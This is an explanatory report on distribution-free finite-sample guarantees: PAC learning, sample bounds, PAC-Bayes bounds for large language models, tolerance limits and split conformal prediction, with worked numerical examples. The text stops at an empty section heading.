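# PAC Learning, Learn-then-Test and Conformal Risk Control: Finite-Sample Guarantees Without Distributional Assumptions

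## What a finite-sample guarantee says

A finite-sample guarantee is a mathematical bound on a predictive model's errors on new data, and it holds for the number of examples actually available. Many results in statistics hold only in the limit, as the number of examples grows to infinity, and don't establish how close 1,000 examples come to that limit. This work in machine learning began in 1984, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning as reaching a low error rate with high probability, whatever source the examples come from. Researchers call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and its guarantee applies to the learning algorithm.

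Later procedures adjust the finished model without changing the learning algorithm. With PAC prediction sets, a model returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, large enough that it rarely misses the right answer. Risk-controlling prediction sets extend the idea to mistakes that differ in severity. Learn-then-Test also handles adjustments where more caution sometimes does more harm. Conformal risk control bounds only the average loss, and extensions from 2026 loosen its conditions. These procedures are appealing partly because their guarantees hold for any model, so nobody has to look inside it. This is useful because modern learning algorithms have mostly been too difficult to analyze directly, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

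### Loss, risk and the calibration set

A loss is a number that measures how bad one output is on one example, usually between 0 and 1. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A loss can also depend on how serious the error is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of MRI scans where leaving out the diagnosis "stroke" has a loss of 100 and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1.

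Risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. When the loss is 0 or 1, the risk is the true error rate, the share of examples the model would get wrong over an endless supply of new ones. Nobody ever observes the risk. Because it is an average over everyone the model is used on, it can also hide differences between groups. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs on 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure.

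A developer splits a sample, meaning a collection of examples with known right answers, into a training set and a calibration set. The developer builds the model with the training set, then uses the calibration set only to choose a setting of the finished model, written λ.

Suppose a classifier gives every candidate answer a score between 0 and 1 and returns all the answers whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold is the setting, and an error is an example whose true answer is missing from the returned list. Lowering the threshold is more cautious because it makes the lists longer and errors rarer. At a threshold of zero, the classifier never errs, but it is useless because it returns every answer. The developer has 1,000 labelled examples that were not used in training. The largest risk the developer will accept is 10%, which is the error tolerance α. The developer will also accept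 a 5% chance, the failure probability δ, that an unlucky sample leads to a threshold with a risk above 10%.

### What the examples have to satisfy

Most of the theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example comes from the same probability distribution and no example influences another. All the results in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) depend on this assumption, which is the only one in the paper that a user cannot verify. Langford gives the example of rain forecasting, where the assumption is a reasonable approximation for days far apart but a poor one for consecutive days.

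Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from one distribution. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

A distribution-free guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided the calibration examples and the new examples come from the same one. The name makes this condition easy to forget. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then changes its scanner, the proof no longer applies and the guarantee may not hold. The training data, however, can come from any distribution. Bates and colleagues note that this is true of their guarantee because its proof relies only on the calibration step.

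With so few assumptions, no useful procedure can guarantee the 10% bound for each individual input when inputs vary continuously, so this route cannot ensure that no patient belongs to a neglected group. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that a procedure that achieves this for every distribution must include each possible answer with probability at least 1−α. Such a procedure does no better than one that ignores the data and returns the full list of answers 90% of the time.

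### Three statements about an error rate

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 38 of 100 test examples. Its observed error rate is 38%, which is known with certainty for those 100 examples. Its true error rate could be lower or higher, and another 100 examples would almost certainly give a different count.

A guarantee in expectation has one parameter, α. It bounds the average loss on a new example:

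E[loss on the new example at the chosen setting] ≤ α

The average is over the draw of all n+1 examples, meaning the n calibration examples and the new one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of this form in *Conformal Risk Control*. It is the natural guarantee to want when many hospitals each calibrate on their own 1,000 patients and we care about the error rate across all of them.

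One hospital may do worse than the average. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate how much worse for conformal prediction, the standard method for building prediction sets with a guarantee in expectation. With 1,000 calibration examples and a tolerance of 10%, the share of new examples whose true answer is in the set typically falls between 88% and 92%, depending on which calibration examples the user drew. Their formula for the spread implies that the true error rate exceeds 10% for about 48% of calibration sets. The guarantee still holds because the error rate averaged over calibration sets is within the tolerance, but a user can't assume that "at most 10%" applies to their own deployed model.

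The same scatter shows up in practice. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a test on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels that the model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%, the mean risk was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 percentage points. (Some of that scatter is measurement noise, as each split left only 781 images for checking.)

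A high-probability guarantee has two parameters:

P(risk at the chosen setting ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ

The guarantee keeps the risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk is an average over new examples with the calibration set held fixed, while the probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a setting whose true error rate exceeds 10%.

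A high-probability guarantee does not imply the guarantee in expectation at the same α, although it sounds stronger. If α is 10% and the risk reaches 100% on the 5% of unlucky calibration sets, the average risk over all draws could be as high as 14.5%. Real procedures stay far below that, but a user still has to choose between the two guarantees.

The guarantee in expectation also needs only exchangeability, whereas the high-probability kind generally needs independent examples. For example, suppose a developer shuffles a deck of 1,000 cards, 100 of them marked as errors, deals 999 for calibration and uses the last as the new example. Averaged over shuffles, the last card is an error exactly 10% of the time, so a 10% bound on the average holds. But the 999 calibration cards determine what the last one is, so given those cards, the error rate on it is either 0% or 100%. It is 100% in a tenth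 of all shuffles, which is twice the failure probability that the developer accepted, and a bigger deck does not help. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain that, in general, a high-probability guarantee requires the calibration examples to concentrate around the true distribution as their number grows, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

"Confidence" has two meanings in these papers. Vovk, like much of the conformal literature, uses "confidence level" for one minus the tolerated error rate, which is 1−α in the notation used here. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, use "confidence" for 1−δ. "90% confidence" can therefore mean a tolerated error rate of 10% in one paper and a 10% chance of drawing a misleading calibration set in another. In this report, the confidence level is always 1−δ, the probability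 over calibration draws that the risk stays within tolerance.

A 95% confidence level describes how often a procedure succeeds over repeated draws, not the probability that a particular setting is safe. Coppola and Mazo found a version of this mistake in published work on certifying the safety of control systems. Their smallest counterexample uses two trial runs, each either safe or unsafe, from which a conformal procedure predicts the next run. If both runs were unsafe, it returns the uninformative set "safe or unsafe". Otherwise it returns "safe". A theorem of Vovk's guarantees that, for any rate E fixed in advance, with probability at least E², the returned set covers at least a share 1−E of future runs.

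Suppose now that the true failure rate is higher than E. The answer "safe" then falls short of the required coverage every time the procedure gives it. The theorem still holds, because both trial runs fail with probability greater than E², and the procedure then returns the set that cannot be wrong. An engineer who sees one safe run and one unsafe run, receives the answer "safe" and concludes from the theorem that the failure rate is probably at most E is mistaken. Coppola and Mazo recommend bounding the failure rate itself with an older tool, a confidence interval computed from the binomial distribution.

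### The binomial tail and the p-value

If a classifier has a true error rate p, how likely is it to make at most k errors on n independent examples? Each example works like the toss of a biased coin. A particular pattern with j errors has probability p^j × (1−p)^(n−j), and there are "n choose j" such patterns, so

P(at most k errors in n) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1−p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k

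This sum is the binomial tail, which equals (1−p)^n when k = 0. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% makes no errors on ten examples about 35% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence of a low error rate.

The tail is more informative with 100 examples. The probability of five or fewer errors is 62% if the true error rate is 5%, 5.8% if it is 10%, and 0.16% if it is 15%. Vovk proves that, for a fixed count k, the tail probability shrinks as the true error rate rises. The developer wants to rule out every error rate above 10%, and checking exactly 10% is enough because few errors are even less likely at higher rates such as 12% or 30%.

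That check is a hypothesis test. The developer hopes to reject the null hypothesis that the risk at a given setting exceeds α. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) attaches one such hypothesis to each candidate setting. A small p-value means that the data fit the null hypothesis badly. For error counts, the p-value is the binomial tail at p = α, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. A developer who approves a given setting only when its p-value is at most 5% will therefore approve it in at most 5% of samples if its risk exceeds α.

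Five errors in 100 give a p-value of 0.058 against a tolerance of 10%. The developer would have to refuse that setting, although its observed error rate is half the tolerance. With four errors the p-value is 0.024 and the setting passes. (The 0.058 is not the probability that the setting is bad. The calculation starts by assuming an error rate of 10% and so cannot deliver the probability of that assumption.)

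Running the same calculation backwards gives an upper confidence bound, the largest true error rate at which the observed count would still have probability at least δ. Approving a setting when this bound is below α is equivalent to approving it when the p-value is below δ, and Bates and colleagues use this equivalence to build their procedure. For 38 errors in 100, Langford computes an exact 90% confidence interval of 30% to 47% for the true rate.

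Langford also warns against a common shortcut, which treats the error count as normally distributed and adds two standard deviations to the observed error rate. If the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives a zero-width interval at an error rate of zero. The shortcut therefore fails for good classifiers, where people most want to use it, because they make few errors.

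All of this applies to a setting that the developer fixed before looking at the examples. In Langford's account, the learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples. The developer with 1,000 examples instead wants to try many thresholds on the calibration set and keep the one that looks best, but that threshold may look good partly by luck. Each procedure handles or avoids this problem in its own way, so each has its own limit on how many errors the 1,000 examples may show before the developer must refuse the setting, given a tolerance of 10% and, where the procedure has one, a failure probability of 5%.

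## Valiant's PAC learning: a guarantee for a learning algorithm

The bounds so far apply to a classifier chosen before looking at the examples, but a learning algorithm looks at the examples first and then picks a classifier that fits them. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked when we can prove that such an algorithm will pick a classifier that also works on new examples, and will finish in a feasible number of steps.

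Valiant's concepts are yes-or-no rules about Boolean variables, which are features that are either true or false. Suppose a mushroom guide records ten such features, and the correct rule is "edible if it has a ring and does not have a red cap". The learner knows what kind of rule to look for but not which features matter. A routine called EXAMPLES gives it random edible mushrooms, with probabilities "determined arbitrarily by nature". A second routine, ORACLE, takes the description of any mushroom and answers whether it is edible. (In a real system the oracle could be a human expert or a database of past observations.)

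In Valiant's definition, a class of rules is learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class and every distribution of positive examples. For any chosen value of a parameter h, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, output a rule that never accepts a case it should reject and wrongly rejects at most a share 1/h of the positive cases. Its running time must be polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the rule being learned. For example, if the task is to identify edible mushrooms and h is 20, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that recognises at least 95% of edible mushrooms and never accepts a poisonous one.

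The ban on false acceptances is not essential. Valiant imposes it because the classes in the paper allow it, and also describes a version with errors in both directions. Using h twice is also just convenient, and Valiant remarks that two independent parameters would be more precise. But the definition must allow for some error and some bad luck. A rare mushroom may never turn up among the examples, so the learner can't count on finding the exact rule. There is also always a small chance of drawing the same few mushrooms over and over.

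### The urn argument

Valiant uses an urn holding a very large number of marbles to explain why a modest number of random examples can be enough for learning. If every marble is a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. Suppose instead that there are only S types, in unknown proportions. How many marbles must someone draw to have a 99% chance of seeing types that together make up at least 99% of the marbles?

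If the draws fail, the types still unseen make up at least 1% of the urn. Those types were also unseen at every earlier draw, so every draw had at least a 1% chance of producing a new type. The draws produced fewer than S new types, because at least one is still missing. If we count each new type as a success, failure therefore means fewer than S successes in a long series of trials, each with a success probability of at least 1%. The marbles that count as successes change as new types are drawn, but the argument uses only the 1% minimum, which holds for every draw.

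Valiant writes L(h, S) for the smallest number of trials, each with a success probability of at least 1/h, that brings the chance of fewer than S successes below 1/h. The paper proves that

L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h)

The proof uses m = 2h(S + ln h) trials, so the expected number of successes is at least 2(S + ln h). A Chernoff bound shows that the chance of S or fewer successes is at most e^(S − m/h) × (m/(hS))^S. Substituting for m gives e^(−S) × h^(−2) × 2^S × (1 + (ln h)/S)^S. The last factor is at most h, so the product is at most (2/e)^S / h, which is less than 1/h.

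With ten types and h = 100, the formula gives about 2,900 draws, while the exact binomial calculation gives just under 1,900. The required number of draws grows with the number of types but does not depend on the size of the urn or the proportions of the types.

Valiant's first learning algorithm works like the urn. It learns rules made of several conditions that must all hold, where each condition is an "or" of at most k features or their negations. The algorithm starts with every possible condition and removes those that a positive example violates. Every positive example satisfies the conditions in the true rule, so these are never removed. The error is therefore one-sided, since the working rule may wrongly reject positive examples but never accepts negative ones. As long as it rejects more than a fraction 1/h of positive examples, the next example has more than a 1/h chance of removing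 a condition. With t variables there are fewer than (2t)^(k+1) conditions to remove, so L(h, (2t)^(k+1)) examples are enough, and the algorithm never uses the oracle.

### Separate parameters for error and failure

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the form of the definition that researchers use now. The learner receives random examples of both kinds, each with its correct label. The labels follow some target rule f from a known class, and the examples can have any distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm must output a rule g with

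P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ε is the error tolerance (α in the other procedures) and δ is the failure probability. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs for a given ε and δ.

Take the mushroom rule again. Each of the ten features must be present, must be absent or does not matter, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules of this kind, which logicians call conjunctions. Valiant's algorithm becomes very simple here:

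1. Start with a rule that makes 20 demands, namely that each feature be both present and absent. No mushroom satisfies it.
2. For each edible mushroom in the sample, delete every demand that it violates.
3. Output the demands that remain.

The algorithm deletes the ten demands that the first edible mushroom fails, and the remaining demands describe that mushroom exactly. If the next edible mushroom is smaller, the algorithm deletes the demand about size. It can ignore the poisonous mushrooms because the working rule still contains every demand of the true rule and so rejects them all. The final rule makes no errors on the sample.

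Will it also do well on new mushrooms? Call the possible rules candidates, and write |H| for their number. (Learning theory calls them hypotheses, but they have nothing to do with the null hypotheses of a statistical test.) Consider one bad candidate, with a true error rate above ε. The probability that it gets m independent examples all right is at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any bad candidate survives the whole sample is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

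m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For the mushrooms, ln(59,049) is 11.0. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is 140 examples. The guarantee applies to any algorithm that finds a candidate with no errors on 140 examples, however it searches.

The term ln|H| accounts for choosing among many candidates. A single rule, fixed in advance, would need only 30 examples, with no errors, for the same guarantee. The other 110 are needed because one of 59,049 rules might fit the sample by luck. The term grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so with 1,000 examples the learner could choose among about 10^42 of them, provided that one makes no errors.

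Lowering the failure probability also takes few extra examples. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement from 140 to 179 examples, while halving ε doubles it to 280. With Valiant's single parameter, a failure probability of 5% requires h = 20, which also forces the error down to 5%. The urn bound applied to the 20 demands then gives a requirement of about 920 positive examples. Most of the difference between 920 and 280 comes from the urn bound's cruder counting.

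Servedio also describes a general method for reducing δ. It takes a learning algorithm that succeeds only some of the time and runs it on several independent samples. A separate step then tests the resulting rules on a few fresh examples and keeps the best. The number of runs grows only with ln(1/δ).

### When no candidate is perfect

The guarantee so far relies on the assumption that one candidate is exactly right, which is rarely true in practice. Two mushrooms with the same ten features may differ in whether they are edible, or the true rule may not be among the candidates. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and allows any joint distribution of examples and labels. The goal is then an error rate within ε of the best candidate's.

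This takes more data. When a perfect candidate exists, one mistake is enough to rule a candidate out. When the best candidate has an error rate of 20%, mistakes are normal, and the learner has to tell 20% from 30% through the noise in the counts. That noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Combining the union bound with an inequality of Hoeffding's shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate satisfies

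true error ≤ observed error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

To make the last term equal to ε, the learner needs (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε² examples. For the mushroom rules and an ε of 10% this is about 700 instead of 140, and halving ε now quadruples the number. (Coming within ε of the best candidate also requires a bound in the other direction, which changes only the constants.)

With 1,000 examples, a tolerance of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, a rule fixed in advance passes the binomial test if it makes at most 84 errors. For the best of 59,049 rules, the union bound divides the 5% equally among the candidates, so the p-value must be below 0.05/59,049, and the rule can make at most 57 errors. The square-root formula is easier to work with but cruder, and would allow only 16 errors.

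### Infinitely many candidates

If the features are real numbers, such as cap width, even a simple class contains infinitely many rules, and ln|H| is infinite. But many of these rules label any given sample identically. Sliding a threshold along 1,000 measurements produces at most 1,001 different labellings, out of 2^1000 possible ones.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class is in this sense. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, it contains a rule that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For a single threshold it is 1. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but no set of four. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of these lines is therefore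 3. More generally, linear rules with n features have VC dimension n+1.

The VC dimension can roughly replace ln|H| in the sample bound. Servedio reports a stronger result, sometimes called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, that the VC dimension determines, up to constant factors, how many examples are sufficient and necessary for PAC learning. For any algorithm, there is some distribution on which it needs about that many examples.

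### What a fast algorithm cannot learn

By the counting argument, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any rule that a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can compute, which is a very rich class. But the obvious algorithm, which tries every circuit until one fits the examples, takes exponential time. Most of Servedio's survey is about which classes an algorithm can learn quickly.

Sometimes learning is hard only because the learner must write its answer in a particular form. One example is the class of rules that accept an example if it satisfies at least one of three conjunctions. Servedio shows that a fast algorithm for learning these rules, with an answer in the same form, would also decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point becomes a positive example and each link a negative one, and a rule of this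 form fits all the examples exactly when such a colouring exists. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves this colouring problem. But Valiant's 1984 algorithm learns the same rules in polynomial time if the learner may write its answer as a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three features or their negations.

Valiant pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable, whatever form the answer takes. A secure cipher is easy to compute, but nobody can learn it from examples, even examples they choose themselves. Agnostic learning is harder still. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear rule that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some linear rule is right on 99% of them.

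These worst-case results apply to algorithms that must succeed on every distribution, so they don't show that training will fail on a particular real problem. They do mean that a developer training a complicated model usually has no theorem that guarantees success in advance.

### Large neural networks

The sample bound is also too weak for modern models. At a tolerance of 10%, each doubling of the number of candidates requires ln 2/0.1, or about seven, more examples. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Choosing among them would require around 110 billion labelled examples, even if one setting were perfect. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives an error bound far above 100%, which researchers call vacuous because it holds for any classifier. The VC dimension does not help because it grows with the number of parameters,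 as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

The bound is this weak because it covers every setting the network could have reached. A large network can fit 1,000 random labels perfectly, but it would then be useless on new examples. If we know only that a network of this size made no errors in training, we can't rule out that it just memorized the labels.

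PAC-Bayes bounds improve on this by weighting candidates unequally. Before seeing the data, the user gives each candidate g a weight P(g), called a prior, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The union bound then gives g a share P(g) × δ of the failure probability instead of an equal share, which replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(g)). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bound of this form. A common choice of prior gives more weight to models with short descriptions. If a program can rebuild the trained model from b bits, the model's prior is about 2^(−b), and ln(1/P(g)) is about b × ln 2. This term depends on how far the trained model can be compressed, so it is small for a simple model even if the class is enormous.

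*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017. By 2022 a compression method had bounded the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, at 40.9% on the ImageNet benchmark.

Finzi and colleagues later applied this approach to the Pythia language models, whose training data are public. They stored each parameter in a few bits and bounded the loss in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In a typical case the training loss is around 2 nats per token, and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, where a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. Random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative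 but loose. It covers only new draws of the next token after contexts from the training data, not whole new documents.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortened the descriptions further. A student model trains only on its own generated text, while a teacher trained on real data selects which samples the student learns from. The starting model and the list of selections are enough to rebuild the final student, so the list serves as its description, and it is short when teacher and student mostly agree. For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the list takes around one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from four-bit storage, even assuming that four-bit storage loses no accuracy, and they get tighter as models grow. But they apply to the student, so a developer who deploys the teacher has no guarantee for it.

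Guarantees are easier to obtain for fine-tuning, because only the change to an existing model has to be described. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then transferred what it had learned to a student model with very few adjustable numbers, rounded to five levels. With a failure probability of 5%, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy. This took roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems per subject, and the student kept 84–97% of the original's performance.

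Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified classifiers that decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. They compressed the fine-tuning of one eight-billion-parameter classifier to as little as 80 bits. On a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, their most compact method gave guaranteed error rates between 16.9% and 22.6% across five models, usually about a percentage point above the measured rates. Standard fine-tuning gave vacuous bounds on the same data because its descriptions took at least 800,000 bits, and 800,000 × ln 2 is more than the number of examples. However, the compact method's measured error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of standard fine-tuning.

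With samples closer to 1,000, the gap is wider. Lamb and colleagues use 792 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 39.4% for a model with one billion parameters, while the measured rate is 20.4%. They guarantee at most 29.7% with 1,344 examples from a different benchmark, where the measured rate is 16.4%. Both guarantees are far above a tolerance of 10%, but the measured rates also exceed it. The guarantees also require that the original model, before fine-tuning, did not depend on the examples used for the certificate.

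### Certifying one finished model

Lamb and colleagues also compared their compression bounds with a much simpler method, which holds some examples out of training and counts the finished model's errors on them. The compression bounds were tighter when the held-out share was very small. Holding out about 10% of the data made the simple bound tighter on the two small benchmarks, and about 1% was enough on a benchmark of 29,000 examples. On the largest benchmark, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

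The simple method does well because it addresses a narrower question. PAC learning concerns whether an algorithm will find a good rule, whatever the target and the distribution. A held-out test only checks whether one existing model is good enough, so there is a single candidate and ln|H| is zero. Thirty held-out examples without an error are enough to certify a 10% error rate with 95% confidence, however many parameters the model has. As Lamb and colleagues point out, such a bound therefore doesn't explain why a model generalises. The test also uses examples that could have gone into training, and it gives no assurance before training that the model will pass.

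For a developer who has a finished model and 1,000 spare examples, this is usually a good tradeoff. But the developer also wants to use those examples to choose a threshold, and choosing among many candidates again weakens the guarantee that the same number of examples can give. The effect is much smaller than in training the model, because the developer is choosing one number instead of a billion.

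## Prediction sets with a tolerance and a confidence level

The developer with 1,000 spare examples still has to choose a threshold, and so far choosing among candidates has always weakened the guarantee. Choosing the threshold doesn't weaken it for prediction sets with one threshold. The developer can allow 84 errors, the same number that the binomial test allows for a single rule fixed in advance. Statisticians were already using the argument behind this result in the 1940s, before PAC learning, with both a tolerance and a confidence level.

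### Tolerance limits

Tolerance limits are bounds, computed from a sample, that contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated probability. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks found a way to set them without knowing the shape of the distribution, as Hulsman (2022) recounts in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. The limits are two of the sampled values, such as the smallest and the largest. In an example from *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, engineers run a simulation 100 times, and the range between the lowest and highest outputs covers more than 95.3% of the output's distribution with 95% probability.

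The reasoning is easiest to follow for an upper limit alone. Suppose a factory measures 1,000 parts, sorts the measurements and sets the limit at the 916th smallest, which leaves 84 above it. Let q be the value that exactly 10% of all parts exceed. Nobody knows q, but it is a fixed number. The limit is too low if it falls below q, and this happens only if at most 84 of the 1,000 measurements exceed q. Each measurement exceeds q with a probability of 10%, whatever the distribution looks like, so the chance of a limit that is too low is the binomial tail:

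P(at most 84 in 1,000, at a rate of 10%) = 4.9%

With 85 measurements above the limit, the chance would be 6.1%, so a 95% confidence level allows at most 84. The factory uses the data to choose the limit, but the proof needs no union bound over the possible limits because it only counts measurements above q, which does not depend on the data.

Statisticians still compare new methods with Wilks's. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that Wilks's limits are often wider than necessary because ranks are whole numbers. With 45 measurements, for example, using the second-largest as the limit gives a failure probability of 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The factory must therefore use the largest, which gives a failure probability of 0.9%, much lower than required.

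Statisticians also knew early on that a guarantee about average coverage differs from one that holds with a stated confidence. In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan considers an engineer who measures 30 batteries and finds a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90. If voltages are normally distributed, the engineer can calculate limits, here 5.65 and 9.39 volts, that contain 95% of all batteries on average over repeated samples. Finding limits that contain at least 80% of batteries with 95% confidence takes a separate calculation. Proschan also shows that an interval designed to contain one future battery 95% of the time is the same as the one that contains 95% of batteries on average, so an interval for the next observation guarantees coverage only on average.

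### Split conformal prediction

Wilks's limits apply to one measured quantity, but the user of a model wants to know which answers are plausible for a given input. Abraham Wald and John Tukey extended tolerance limits to several dimensions in the 1940s. A region that contains most input-answer pairs also gives a set of answers for each input. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms*, point out that this approach is wasteful because a region in many dimensions is harder to construct than an interval for one number.

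Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by reducing every example to a single score. (Vovk calls the method inductive conformal prediction.) For the classifier with 1,000 calibration examples and a tolerance of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on other data.
2. For each calibration example, record the score that the model gives to the true answer. A low score means that the model fits the example poorly.
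3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank α(n+1), rounded down. Here α(n+1) is 100.1, so the threshold is the 100th lowest score.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at least the threshold.

If no two scores are equal, exactly 99 calibration examples have a true answer that scores below the threshold. If the 1,001 examples are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The method makes an error only if the new score is among the lowest 100, so the probability of an error is 100/1,001, or just under 10%. The same argument for any n and α gives Vovk's Proposition 1, that the probability of an error is at most α. Ties between scores can only make errors rarer.

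A poor model still gets its 90% coverage, but needs long lists to achieve it. The answers can also be numbers. Hulsman describes a version in which a model predicts a low and a high value, and the calibration step widens or narrows this interval by the same amount for every input. The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of the interval, and is negative if the answer lies inside. (Here a high score means a poor fit, so the threshold is near the top of the sorted list.)

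### Adding the confidence level

The probability in Proposition 1 is an average over calibration sets. Vovk's 2012 paper adds the second parameter, δ. It defines a method as (ε, δ)-valid if its sets have probability at least 1−δ of covering at least a share 1−ε of new examples, whatever the distribution. This is the high-probability guarantee with missed answers as the loss and ε in place of α. Researchers call it training-conditional coverage because it concerns the coverage a user gets from the data actually drawn. "Training" here includes the calibration examples.

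Vovk shows that split conformal prediction already has this property, though at a slightly higher error rate than the one the user asked for. If the user runs it at level ε with n calibration examples, Proposition 2a guarantees an error rate of at most E with probability 1−δ, provided that

E ≥ ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples, a level of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the square root is 0.039, so the guaranteed error rate is 13.9%. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but crude. Proposition 2b skips that step and uses the binomial tail itself. It requires

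δ ≥ P(at most ⌊ε(n+1) − 1⌋ errors in n, at a rate of E)

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the count in brackets is 99, and the guaranteed error rate falls to 11.6%. When ties between scores have probability zero, this condition is exact, so no better analysis of the same threshold could give a lower figure.

The proof is the argument about the factory with the direction reversed. A share E of all true answers have scores below some fixed but unknown value. The error rate exceeds E only if the chosen threshold is above that value, and then at most 99 of the calibration scores can lie below the value. In an appendix, Vovk derives both propositions from the older theory by applying a one-sided version of Wilks's limits to the calibration scores.

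Vovk also compares Proposition 2b with Langford's bound for a held-out test, where the developer fixes the classifier and then counts its errors. Both bounds use the same binomial tail. Choosing the threshold in split conformal prediction does not weaken the bound, because the developer fixes the number of errors and then uses the data to determine the threshold.

A developer who wants the true error rate to stay below 10%, rather than below 11.6%, can run the method at a stricter level. By Proposition 2a, that level is 10% minus 3.9 percentage points, or about 6.1%, which allows 60 errors among the 1,000 examples. The exact tail allows 84 errors, so the threshold becomes the 85th lowest score instead of the 100th.

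Hulsman works out how to convert each kind of guarantee into the other. For split conformal prediction with 84 errors allowed, the average error rate is 85/1,001, or 8.5%, far below the general worst case of 14.5%. The extra confidence therefore requires about 1.5 percentage points more average coverage, which makes the lists longer.

Vovk tested the method on 4,601 emails, using 2,602 to train a spam filter, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. At a level of 5%, the measured error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits and averaged 5.75%. Proposition 2b guarantees an error rate of at most about 6.2% with 95% confidence, and three of the eight measured rates were close to or above that bound. But with only 1,000 test emails, each measured rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Vovk concludes that the results do not grossly violate training-conditional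 validity, and reports that other random splits usually gave fewer errors.

The filter's sets also missed the true label more often for spam (9.1%) than for legitimate email (3.6%). Vovk corrects this by calibrating each class separately, comparing a candidate label's score only with the scores of calibration examples that have that label. The error rates were then 5.2% for spam and 5.1% for legitimate email. This works as long as each class has enough calibration examples.

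### A threshold as a learning problem

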